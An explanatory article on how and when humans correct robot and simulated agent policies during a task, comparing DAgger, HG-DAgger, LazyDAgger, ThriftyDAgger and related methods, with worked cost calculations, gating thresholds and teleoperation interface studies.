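# When a human should step in: correcting robots and simulated agents during a task

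## What it means to correct an agent during a task

Robots and simulated agents often learn a task by imitating people, and a person often watches them perform it. Correcting an agent during a task means changing what it does next while the task can still succeed. For example, a robot arm may have to pick up a ring and thread it over an upright cylinder. As the arm lowers the ring, the ring tilts and wedges against the cylinder's side, and the arm keeps pushing. A person at a keyboard could take control, lift the ring, level it and lower it again. But the arm might have freed the ring without help, in which case the person would have interrupted their own work unnecessarily.

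*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated version of this task. The parts of the task have standard names. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the arm's observations into its next action. The state is the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the position and orientation of the ring. An action is one small command to move, rotate, open or close the gripper. An attempt lasts at most 175 steps. The supervisor is the person who can step in, and an intervention is anything the supervisor does during the attempt that changes the arm's next action. The gate is the rule that determines, at each step, whether the policy or the supervisor controls the arm.

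### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce a person's actions. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, fits the policy to recorded pairs of state and action. A skilled person rarely jams the ring, so the recordings contain few jammed rings, and the policy's output in such a state is little better than a guess. A slightly wrong movement tilts the ring, which puts the arm in a state a little further from anything in the recordings, where the next movement is likely to be worse. This process is called compounding error. In the ring task, behavior cloning succeeded in only 24 of 100 attempts, although Hoque and colleagues gave it extra demonstrations to match the human input that the interactive methods received.

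Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast the damage can grow. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in the kind of state the expert visits. Count each bad step as a cost of 1. The policy can go wrong at any of T steps, and in the worst case every step after that is bad too, so the extra cost can reach

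T × ε × T = T²ε.

With ε at one in a thousand, the policy can take up to 10 bad steps in a task of 100 steps, and up to 40 in a task of 200. If the policy instead errs at rate ε in the states it reaches by its own actions, it takes at most uTε extra bad steps, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over right after it. If u is 5, that is at most half a bad step in the shorter task and one in the longer. The bound grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically, as long as u stays small. It stays small when an expert can level a tilted ring in a few steps. But if the ring rolls off the table, u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again.

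To get a policy that performs well in its own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy runs the task. Optionally, a weighted coin toss at each step lets the expert's action through instead, less and less often as training goes on.
3. For every state that came up in the run, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
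4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track at any point. Policies that learned only from a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap of training per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger added those states to the training data.

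It is less clear than the two formulas suggest how much of this applies to current robots. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error of behavior cloning can also grow linearly with task length if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a network for giving low probability to the expert's action. The proof assumes a deterministic expert, one network for all time steps, and a class of networks that can represent the expert exactly. The paper also shows that, under these conditions, querying the expert during training brings no improvement without further assumptions. The assumption of exact representation looks doubtful for robots, since a person sees and remembers things that the cameras do not record. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner could not match the expert exactly, and the error of behavior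 cloning depended strongly on task length, while DAgger's error depended on it less.

In the worst case, errors grow faster with continuous actions, such as joint movements. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system where disturbances die out on their own. Common design choices in robotics, such as executing several actions per prediction or sampling actions from a diffusion model, avoid this worst case as long as the system is stable.

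Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied a simulated furniture task in which an arm inserts a table leg and screws it in. They judged compounding error a major factor when the policy had 100 demonstrations and a minor one when it had 200 or more. They also ran three rounds of 40 corrections each. The corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but not a policy that kept aligning the leg without ever inserting it. That policy's input was two camera frames, which don't show how long the aligning has gone on, and the expert's corrections included the same pauses and repeated alignments. A supervisor may therefore interrupt a failure many times without the resulting training data removing it.

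DAgger has a more practical flaw when the expert is a person. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that supplying an action for every state is too much work, and the expert in DAgger experiments was usually another program. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) identifies a deeper problem, which is that people have to label actions without being in control. A driver who turns the wheel while the car follows the policy gets no feedback on whether the turn was right. If the car carries out a random share of the driver's actions, the steering seems to lag, and the driver starts to steer differently from usual, which makes the labels worse. To address this, HG-DAgger gives the person uninterrupted control for as long as they want it.

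### Forms of intervention

A takeover of that kind is the best-studied intervention, but there are cheaper ones, and they leave different records behind.

| Intervention | What the supervisor does about the jammed ring | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Steers the arm until the ring is level and moving down | A run of states with the right action for each |
| Block | Refuses the next downward push | One wrong action, without the right one |
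| Waypoint | Marks a point above the cylinder for the gripper to reach | A target, without the movements that lead there |
| Answer | Replies to a question: the ring is tilted, not too tight | A fact that narrows down the next action |
| Reset | Puts the ring back where it started | A failed attempt and a fresh start |

Unlike a correction, a full demonstration leaves out the agent's own mistakes, because the person chooses every state from start to finish. A rating after the event comes too late to save the run. It is easier to give, since the person only has to recognize good performance, not produce it, but it provides no replacement action, so the agent has to find a better one by trial and error. An emergency stop can prevent damage in time, but it ends the attempt, whereas an intervention is meant to let the task continue. Methods that learn from corrections also assume that the corrected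 motion serves the task better than the one it replaces, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) states explicitly.

Supervisors step in to rescue the present run and to improve later ones, and the best moment for one purpose may be a poor moment for the other. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave supervisors a headset that drew the robot's next second and a half of planned motion into the room, so that they could take over before an error. With five correction episodes per condition, a diffusion policy reached an average success rate of 70.3%, against 44.0% with HG-DAgger. A larger pretrained model reached 76.9%, against 57.8%. The new method also changed the training objective, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of timing. More direct evidence comes from a separate comparison, in which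 policies that learned from early corrections made about a tenth as many needless recovery motions as policies that learned from late ones. If supervisors always step in after a ring has jammed, the training data fill up with lifting and levelling, and the arm may then lift and level a ring that was going down well. But supervisors still have to show the way out of a jam occasionally, or the arm will get stuck, like Mario at the obstacle.

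### When an interruption is worth its cost

Both purposes fit into one inequality. Let p₀ be the chance that the run fails if the supervisor leaves the agent alone, p₁ the chance that it fails with help, L the cost of a failure, V the value of the new data for later runs, and C the cost of the interruption. Stepping in pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × L + V > C.

Suppose a jammed ring leads to failure 30% of the time, help cuts that to 5%, and clearing up and starting over after a failure takes 10 minutes. Help then saves 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes on average, which justifies a 2-minute interruption even if the recording is useless. A 3-minute interruption is worthwhile only if the recording saves more than half a minute in later runs. That later saving, V, is hard to estimate beforehand because it depends on how often the same trouble will recur and whether the training changes anything. It was probably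 close to zero for the endless aligning that Zeng and colleagues observed.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, credit work from 1999 with the core of the rule, which is that an agent should hand over control whenever the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of deciding alone. The difficulty is getting the numbers right, and p₁ is as doubtful as p₀ because people make mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues point out that two controllers, each stable on its own, can become unstable when control passes back and forth between them, in which case help raises the chance of failure.

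*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a simulated robot that has just failed and can either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a simulated supervisor. Penalties are measured in units of one retry. The right repair has a penalty of 1, a wrong repair 11 (including undoing it and starting over), and a question 3. The supervisor names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59 and act when it is above. For example, asking averages 5.4 against 7.0 for acting at p = 0.4, but 4.8 against 3.0 at p = 0.8. The threshold falls to 0.24 if the penalty for a question is 6, and if it is 10 the robot should never ask.

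The robot therefore needs a usable value of p, and Pathak and Krishna found that current models do not provide one. They had open vision-language models, which take images and text as input, choose whether to ask. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether the diagnosis was right, and the models did not adjust how often they asked when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision should be based on measured accuracy instead.

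Besides helping now or not at all, the supervisor can wait. In the jammed-ring example, leaving V aside, suppose that a few seconds of watching would show for certain whether the ring will come free. Stepping in at once takes 2 minutes and carries a 5% chance of losing 10 more, for an average loss of 2.5 minutes. A supervisor who waits has to interrupt only in the 30% of cases where the ring stays stuck, so the average loss drops to 1.1 minutes if late help works as well as early help. But during the delay, the arm may bend the ring or knock it off the table. If late help fails in more than about 63% of the stuck cases, stepping in at once loses less time on average.

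The same choice arises with an automatic gate. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) built a gate that calls for help when a separate model's estimate of task progress drops sharply or stops rising. The gate detects a dropped ring quickly, but it detects a stalled one only after estimated progress has stayed flat for a whole window of observations. Li and colleagues tried many settings and plotted accuracy against the time at which the gate called. They defined accuracy as the average of the share of failing runs caught and the share of successful runs left alone. At its most accurate setting, the gate scored at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks. That score counts a failing run as caught however late the call comes, even if the ring is already on the floor, so it has to be read together with the delay.

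Sometimes an agent can make waiting safer. Scerri and colleagues built software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group and often had to ask their users what to do, but the users did not always reply. An assistant could postpone the meeting to give its user more time to answer, though this inconvenienced everyone else. Similarly, a robot arm could lift the ring clear and hold still while it waits for a person, if the ring is not yet wedged too tightly to lift.

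### Who decides

In human-gated control, the supervisor watches and decides when to take over. In robot-gated control, the agent requests help when its estimated uncertainty or chance of failure crosses a threshold. The inequality applies to both, but under human gating it must also include the time the supervisor spends watching. Help with the jammed ring left a net gain of half a minute, so a supervisor who watched for five minutes to catch that one jam has lost time overall, unless the recording makes up the difference.

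Robot gating frees the supervisor between requests, which matters most when one person looks after several robots. The robot needs an estimate of whether it needs help that is good enough to tell a jam from a slow descent, because every false alarm wastes 2 minutes and every missed jam may ruin the run. Li and colleagues write that the usual estimates have drawbacks, because failure predictors need examples of failure, which may be dangerous to collect, and uncertainty scores must be recalibrated whenever training changes the policy.

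Time is only part of the burden on a supervisor. Researchers measure that burden by combining the number of switches of control with the time spent in control, for which Hoque and colleagues give a formula. Many also ask supervisors how hard the work felt, usually with NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s that combines ratings on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and effort, into one workload score from 0 to 100.

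## The supervisor decides: HG-DAgger and the controls for taking over

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, leaves every switch of control to the supervisor. Kelly and colleagues designed it for learning from human experts in real-world systems and tested it on driving, and researchers now routinely compare new ways of correcting robot arms with it. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and behavior cloning on the recording produces a first policy.
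2. The policy runs the task while the expert watches. On seeing the agent enter an unsafe state, the expert takes control, steers back to a safe state and returns control to the policy.
3. The program records the expert's actions, together with the agent's sensor readings, only while the expert is in control.
4. After a set number of runs, the program adds these pairs to the data and retrains the policy, as in DAgger, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

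Let P be the set of states that the expert considers safe, and let the gate g be 0 inside P and 1 outside it. At each step the agent carries out

g × (expert's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action).

P exists only in the expert's judgment, so nobody has to write it down. That judgment can draw on things the agent's sensors miss and can change as the policy improves. But Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people cannot recognize danger and react to it fast enough.

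### Doubt and its threshold

HG-DAgger also yields an estimate of where the finished policy is likely to fail. The policy is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that each propose an action. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble the training data and to diverge elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues call the size of the disagreement "doubt". In the driving task each network outputs a steering angle and a speed. If v₁ is the variance of the proposed angles and v₂ the variance of the proposed speeds, then

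doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

For example, variances of 0.03 and 0.04 give a doubt of 0.05. High doubt should go along with danger, partly because the policy has had little practice in high-doubt states and partly because experts avoid dangerous states, which is one reason data are scarce there.

The program logs the doubt each time the expert takes over, and sets the threshold for too much doubt at the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, that would be the mean of the last 10 entries. It leaves out the earlier entries because they come from cruder policies that behave less like the final one.

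An alarm set at the average doubt over takeovers is rather lax. If the logged values are spread evenly around their mean, it would have missed about half of those last takeovers, because doubt was below the threshold. Networks trained on the same data can also output the same wrong action, which keeps doubt low. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the finished policy, not to control the car. They proposed that a later system could switch to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds the threshold.

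### The driving experiments

The test road had two lanes in one direction, with stationary cars about 30 meters apart, each in a random lane. The policy had to weave between them without leaving the road. Its inputs were the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane. Kelly and colleagues compared behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. All three started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then received about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. The last round of HG-DAgger produced fewer because by then the expert had little to correct.

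In simulation, on eight fixed road layouts, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger's results became erratic in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' labels got worse as the steering seemed to lag more. The settings fit that explanation, since the car carried out the driver's action 85% of the time in the first round but only about 44% in the fifth.

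To test the doubt threshold, the HG-DAgger researchers started the simulated car in states with doubt below it and in states with doubt above it, all from the same range of positions, headings, speeds and distances to obstacles. The policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer from the low-doubt starts, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures from the high-doubt starts. Some of the high-doubt starts may have been harder, for instance closer to the edge of the road, so the comparison doesn't prove that doubt measures gaps in the training. This matters little for a warning signal, as long as trouble follows high doubt. On 40 random layouts, the threshold was also close to the best possible value for telling free road from obstacles and off-road ground.

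The real-world test used a full-size car with a safety driver on board. A second person, who could see the simulated road and obstacles, drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals. On five layouts, the cloned policy hit one simulated car and left the road six times. DAgger's policy hit one car and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometer each. A difference of one collision over so short a distance doesn't show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more road tests.

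### Controls for a robot arm

The driver in that test took over by turning the wheel, a familiar movement that also began the correction, and pressed a button to hand control back. A robot arm has no such obvious control. Its gripper can move in three directions, rotate about three axes, and open and close. With a keyboard, each of these movements needs its own keys, and people tend to correct one thing at a time. Many laboratories instead use a space mouse, a knob on a small base that the user pushes and twists. The arm keeps moving for as long as the knob is off center. Another common choice is a handheld virtual-reality (VR) controller, whose movements the gripper copies.

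Whether the VR controller or the space mouse works better depends on the task. Aoki and Itadera (2026), in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, had 23 people push buttons and turn knobs with a remote-controlled arm for three minutes at a time. They pushed more buttons with the VR controller but turned more knobs with the space mouse, because a half turn with the VR controller takes a large or interrupted wrist movement. Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, tested 25 people and found no significant difference in success on two slow tasks. But people managed to flip an object in a pan in 31% of attempts with the VR controller and in none with the space mouse, which smooths out a sudden flick of the wrist. Everyone used the VR controller first, so they had more practice by the time they used the space mouse but may have been tired.

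People can also take hold of the robot arm and guide it. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), users rated this more intuitive than a VR controller or a space mouse, and it gave the cleanest training data. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a study with only eight participants, also found that guiding the arm by hand had the lowest workload, although a joystick worked best for simply picking up a peg.

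### Why a takeover is harder than a demonstration

In all four comparisons, people controlled the robot from the start. In a takeover, the arm is already moving or pressing on something, and the supervisor's hand is usually in a different position from the gripper. If the robot copies the hand's absolute position, it jumps when control switches. A space mouse avoids the jump, but *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervisors still need a short time to adjust, because they see the arm from a different angle and it responds with a delay. They also rarely match the robot's pushing force immediately. These first moments make poor training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which applies HG-DAgger to several robots at once, discards the first few candidate training examples from each takeover to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements.

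The jump is worst with robot hands that have many joints. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two robot hands with 21 joints each, which operators controlled through sensor gloves. In one test, the robot held a drill or a bread clip while the operator switched control back and forth, for 30 takeovers per task and method. When the robot hand copied the operator's pose directly, it often dropped the object or let go of the drill's trigger. Copying only how far the operator's fingers had moved since the takeover shrank the jump by 99.8% in the bread-clip task. But because the robot's fingers no longer matched the operator's exactly, this method did worse in a separate test, in which operators picked up the drill and pressed its trigger. They succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with all 10 with direct copying.

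Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, applied the same principle to robot arms. While the supervisor holds down a button on the VR controller, the arm copies the hand's movements relative to where the hand was when they pressed the button. In other systems, the person matches the robot's pose before taking over. Operators of *DexPIE* (2026) follow the robot's pose and then take over with a keyboard command. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a display that shows the operator's pose beside the robot's, and a two-second transition from the robot's last hand command to the operator's.

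### Paired arms that mirror the robot

*RoboCopilot* (2025) presents a mechanical solution, a motorized "leader" arm that the supervisor moves and the robot arm follows. The connection works in both directions, so the supervisor feels the forces that act on the robot. When the policy is in control, the leader arm follows the robot instead, and its motors hold it stiffly to the robot's position. The motors loosen when the supervisor takes over, so that the arm is easy to move.

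A supervisor who takes over therefore doesn't have to align the leader arm with the robot first. If the robot has wedged a ring against its cylinder, the leader arm is already in the corresponding pose, and the supervisor can feel the cylinder resist while working the ring free. The supervisor can also save data and reset the robot with buttons on the device instead of a keyboard. The disadvantage is the cost of the hardware, which is partly why Hu and colleagues chose ordinary VR controllers.

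In one set of tests, *RoboCopilot* compared behavior cloning with training that started from 10 demonstrations and then used interventions. Training on interventions produced significantly better policies. One version updated the policy continually as interventions came in, and the other trained a new policy from scratch on the same data. But the interventions came from an expert policy, which had no hands to align and no need to feel forces, so the results support learning from interventions in general but provide no evidence about the mirrored arms.

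### Correcting without taking over completely

At least for robot arms, some recent results contradict HG-DAgger's premise that people give better corrections when they have full control. Xu and colleagues mounted a handle with a force sensor on the arm and let the policy keep running while the supervisor pushed, so the supervisor could feel what the policy was doing and add a small correction. For comparison, they used the same handle for ordinary takeovers, during which the policy had no influence. With 50 correction episodes for each method, a policy trained on pushes succeeded in all 20 attempts at flipping up books on a shelf, while one trained on takeovers succeeded 55% of the time. In fitting a belt onto two pulleys, the success rates were 70% with pushes and 40% with takeovers. The takeover data sometimes led to large, jerky movements.

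Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, mixed the two sources of control in software. During a correction the robot carries out

(1 − α) × (person's action) + α × (policy's action),

where α, the policy's share, shrinks when the person steers in a different direction from the policy, when the policy is in unfamiliar territory, or when the person pushes hard on the controls. On average the policy kept about half the control. After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the robot scooped almonds successfully in 50% of attempts, against 15% with HG-DAgger, and put away groceries in 70%, against 40%.

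These findings conflict less with the driving experiments than they seem to. People may not need full control all the time, as long as they can get it quickly. DAgger either carries out the driver's action or ignores it, depending on a coin toss, and this feels like lag. Blending shifts control gradually between the person and the policy, in response to the person. Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot took to match the person's command closely. The median was 0.20 seconds with their method and 0.15 with HG-DAgger, but 1.15 seconds when the policy's share was fixed at one half.

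Human gating also depends on the supervisor's ability to recognize problems and demonstrate how to recover from them. Smith and colleagues found that blending shortened the work when 14 novices made the corrections, but they found no difference in perceived workload. Training on the novices' HG-DAgger corrections lowered the success rate for almond scooping to zero.

### Letting a program do most of the work

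Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy-IIL*, cut the amount of steering that people have to do. The person gives a single demonstration. A program, which they call the assistant expert, then finds the object in the camera image, works out how its position differs from the one in the demonstration, and shifts the recorded path to fit. The assistant gives the remaining demonstrations, and it also provides most of the corrections:

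1. A random draw determines whether the assistant or the policy controls the next eight actions. The assistant's chance is 70% in the first round and falls to 24% by the fourth.
2. Close to the object, where errors are most likely to ruin the attempt, only the assistant acts.
3. The person watches and takes over when the attempt is about to fail.
4. Training uses the actions of the person and the assistant and ignores those of the policy.

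On two simulated and two real tasks, the share of actions that came from a person was a ninth to a tenth of the share with HG-DAgger and two related methods, while average success rates differed by less than 4%. The policy could also learn to outperform the assistant. On the simulated tasks, it was slightly worse than the assistant with 30 demonstrations but better with 80, for example 97.8% against 91.7% at putting a basketball through a hoop.

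Ten people rated their workload on the simulated tasks using the unweighted NASA-TLX, and five of them also rated the real tasks. The average score fell by slightly more than half on all four tasks, including from 56.5 to 25.3 for basketball and from 81.7 to 38.3 for putting a toy duck into a cooker. The drop is large and consistent, but it is unclear how Zhang and colleagues got a p-value below 0.01 for the real tasks. The test they used cannot give a p-value below about 0.03 with five pairs of scores, so they must have pooled scores or counted repeated ratings separately.

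It is also much smaller than the drop in human actions. Workload scores don't translate directly into amounts of work, but a likely reason for the difference is that participants still had to watch every run. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the active effort of steering from the passive effort of monitoring, and their method reduces only the effort of steering.

### The cost of constant watching

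The main argument against human gating is that the supervisor must monitor every run, and each correction takes more monitoring as the policy improves. If a task takes two minutes and the policy needs help in half of its runs, the supervisor watches for four minutes per correction. If it needs help in one run out of 20, the supervisor watches for 40 minutes per correction and, after so long without incident, may well miss the moment to step in. Measures of burden that count only switches and time in control leave out this monitoring. Zhang and colleagues add that tired experts may record worse data.

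Having a person watch is more worthwhile early in training. A new policy fails often, so little of the watching is wasted, and its uncertainty estimates are least reliable then because it has been trained on so little data. A person doesn't need those estimates to see that a gripper is heading for the wrong side of a ring before anything has gone wrong, and can wait longer before stepping in once the policy has performed well. How early people actually step in has to be measured, and it varies with the person and the robot.

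*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that human gating in HG-DAgger in effect ties each expert to a single robot. In its proposed system, the robot predicts the contact forces of inserting a part and calls for a person when the measured forces differ from the prediction, so one expert can supervise several robots. The expert no longer has to watch, but a jam that produces no unusual force will go unnoticed.

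## The robot asks within a budget: LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger

Unexpected contact force is one possible signal that a robot needs help. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues tested on the ring task, uses two signals that don't depend on touch: how unfamiliar the current state is, and how likely the policy is to fail from there. The user also sets a budget for how often the robot may ask for help. ThriftyDAgger grew out of three earlier methods, SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger, and most of its parts address their weaknesses.

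### Predicting disagreement with the expert

DAgger needs the expert's action for every state that the policy visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, which needs fewer expert actions because it trains a classifier alongside the driving policy. The classifier predicts from the camera image whether the policy's steering angle differs from the expert's by more than a threshold. If it predicts a larger difference, the state counts as unsafe and the expert drives. Only these states go into the new training data. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe.

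The SafeDAgger paper tested its method in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. A cloned policy drove poorly alone but perfectly when the classifier could call in the expert program, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself. A policy trained with DAgger on the same number of examples improved more slowly.

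A program can easily take over for a single step of the simulation, a thirtieth of a second, but a person needs time to see what is going on. If the classifier's output hovers around the threshold, control passes back and forth faster than anyone can follow. Zhang and Cho also ran a version that predicted disagreement one second ahead, with similar results, but one second is short notice for someone busy with something else.

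Disagreement between the policy and the expert is also a poor measure of danger. The two can choose quite different movements without harm while the gripper crosses open space, but a small difference can jam a ring as the gripper lowers it over a cylinder. A threshold strict enough to catch that small difference therefore makes the robot ask for help needlessly in open space.

### Measuring disagreement among networks

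*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a measure of "doubt", the disagreement among several networks, which Kelly and colleagues also used to assess their finished driving policy. The policy may act only when doubt is low and its action is close to the expert's. Like Kelly and colleagues' threshold, this rule is based on the idea that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous.

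To compare the two conditions, Menda and colleagues used a pendulum that the policy had to bring upright and hold there. The pendulum's angle and speed fully describe its state, so the researchers could map where each condition let the policy act. They set the thresholds so that both conditions permitted the same total area. The doubt condition let the policy act in states close to the recorded ones, while the condition based on closeness to the expert's action permitted scattered patches, some of them in dangerous regions where the policy matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running task, the doubt condition also produced better policies for the same loss in the joint performance of policy and expert.

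But EnsembleDAgger saves a human expert little work. It checks whether the policy's action is close to the expert's, so the expert has to supply actions even while the policy is in control. DAgger has the same labeling problem. Menda and colleagues also gave no method for choosing the thresholds, and they noted that their reasoning fails at "bottleneck" states, where the expert has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. Threading the ring is a bottleneck because every successful demonstration brings the ring close to a jam.

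### Separate thresholds for asking and handing back

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, addressed the constant switching. They gave the example of a supervisor who performs 20 actions in total. If each switch of control takes as long as five actions, a supervisor who takes over 10 times for two actions each spends 100 time units on the 20 switches, and the whole job takes 120. Taking over only twice, for 10 actions each, reduces the total to 40.

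LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's classifier for requesting help but changes what happens afterwards:

1. While the person is in control, the program compares the person's action directly with the action the policy would have taken. It no longer needs a prediction.
2. Control returns to the policy only when the difference falls below a second threshold, which is lower than the one for asking.
3. During training, the program adds small random disturbances to the person's actions, so that the recording covers more of the states around the trouble spot.

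The two thresholds work like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21, instead of switching at 20 in both directions. On three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as supervisor, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, a mean of 60%, and its policies performed as well or better. Counting both switches and actions, LazyDAgger reduced the supervisor's total work on one task however much work a switch took. On the other two, it did so only if a switch took more work than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively.

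A test with a real robot and a human supervisor shows how much the rule for handing back control matters. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policy was fixed during the test, so only the gate differed. The robot succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with SafeDAgger's gate and in 8 of 10 with LazyDAgger's. Switches fell from 53 to 21, while human actions rose from 34 to 43. Both gates used the same criterion for requesting help, but SafeDAgger's returned control before the cloth was past the difficult stage, and half of its trials ran out of actions. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't ask for help although the person would have acted very differently. The second threshold can't prevent such failures because it only takes effect after a request.

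The two thresholds also need tuning. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) tried several pairs on a double-pendulum balancing task, where they counted a score of 5,000 as success. LazyDAgger scored about 8,900 with one pair and under 300 with the loosest. They also found that, on a simulated running task, LazyDAgger averaged 536 switches before the policy could manage alone, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger, although the number varied widely between runs. Neither method was consistently better on their other tasks.

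### Two reasons to ask

ThriftyDAgger estimates novelty and risk instead of predicting disagreement. To estimate novelty, it trains five networks, each on a different random sample of the supervisor's actions. A state's novelty is the variance of the five networks' proposed actions, averaged over the action's components, such as sideways movement and rotation.

A robot that relies on novelty alone can fail to detect trouble in familiar situations. When the ring wedges against the cylinder, the arm is in almost the same pose as in a good insertion, and the recordings contain many good insertions. All five networks may then output the same downward push, so novelty stays low even though the ring is stuck. This becomes more likely as training continues, because each correction of a jam makes jams more familiar, even if the policy hasn't learned to get out of them.

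Risk is meant to cover these cases. ThriftyDAgger trains another network to estimate a Q-function, here the chance that the policy will complete the task after taking action a in state s. Formally, Q(s, a) is the average of γᵏ over possible continuations, where k is the number of steps until success and a continuation that never succeeds counts as zero. The constant γ is 0.9999, so success after 175 steps still counts as 0.98, and Q is close to a plain probability. Then

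risk = 1 − Q(s, a),

where a is the action that the policy proposes.

In training, the target for Q is 1 if the recorded state is a success. Otherwise, it is γ times the network's current estimate for the next state, assuming the policy chooses the next action. For example, if the estimate after a downward push is 0.4, the target for the push is also about 0.4. Over many repetitions, low values spread from dead ends to the states that lead into them. A jam that the policy seldom escapes therefore gets a high risk, even if all five networks agree on what to do there.

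The network needs examples of what happens when nobody helps, so in the ring task the robot made 10 unaided attempts after every 2,000 steps of training. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine a failed attempt could damage something. The method also needs a way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

The gate combines the two estimates as follows:

- The robot requests help if novelty **or** risk is above its threshold for asking.
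- It takes control back if the person's action is close to what the policy would do **and** risk is below a lower threshold.

A novel state triggers a request by itself, so the risk estimate matters only in fairly familiar states, where there is training data to support it. To decide when to hand back control, the program uses the difference between the human's action and its own, as LazyDAgger does, because this indicates familiarity more precisely than agreement among networks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the method can only be as good as its estimates of novelty and risk.

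### Thresholds from a budget

Users of SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger have to choose their thresholds by trial and error. With ThriftyDAgger, they set a budget α, the share of time steps at which they are willing to receive a request. The program then sets two thresholds for asking, one for risk and one for novelty, each at the (1 − α) quantile of the values in states that the policy has already visited. With α at 1% and 1,000 visited states, each threshold lies just below the 10 highest values.

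The program hands control back to the robot only when risk is below its median over the visited states and the difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's is below its average over the states in which the supervisor acted. It recalculates these thresholds after every attempt, so the user doesn't have to retune them as the policy changes.

The budget applies separately to each of the two estimates, so together they can trigger requests up to twice as often as the user asked for. In the ring task, with a budget of 1%, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

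The budget also doesn't limit how long each takeover lasts, and takeovers are long because the robot resumes control only when the risk falls below the median. A supervisor who has levelled a jammed ring must keep going until the risk is lower than in half of all the states the policy has visited. Takeovers under ThriftyDAgger lasted about 49 actions on average, compared with 14 under HG-DAgger, 12 under LazyDAgger and fewer than 5 under SafeDAgger. With a nominal budget of 1%, the person was in control for 42% of the training steps.

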